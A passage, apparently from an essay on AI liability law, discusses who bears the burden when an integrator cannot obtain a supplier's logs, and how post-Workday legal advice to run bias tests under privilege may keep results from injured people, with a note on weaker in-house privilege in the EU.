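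The same wording partly protects firms that can't get a supplier's records. A court should not presume a defect merely because A failed to produce logs that only C holds. But A might need those logs to rebut another presumption, and could end up paying for a fault it could not investigate. That burden is especially heavy for small integrators, but A should still bear it rather than the injured customer, because A chose B as a supplier and could at least have asked what was in the score. A can also keep its own record of every request and reply without anyone's permission.

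Lawsuits can also encourage firms to shield their records from disclosure. After the Workday ruling, Maatman and colleagues advised companies to run bias tests under lawyers' direction so that privilege would protect the results. Companies might then test their models more thoroughly, but people harmed by those models would be unlikely to see the results. This strategy may work less well in the EU, where many countries do not give in-house lawyers' communications the same protection.
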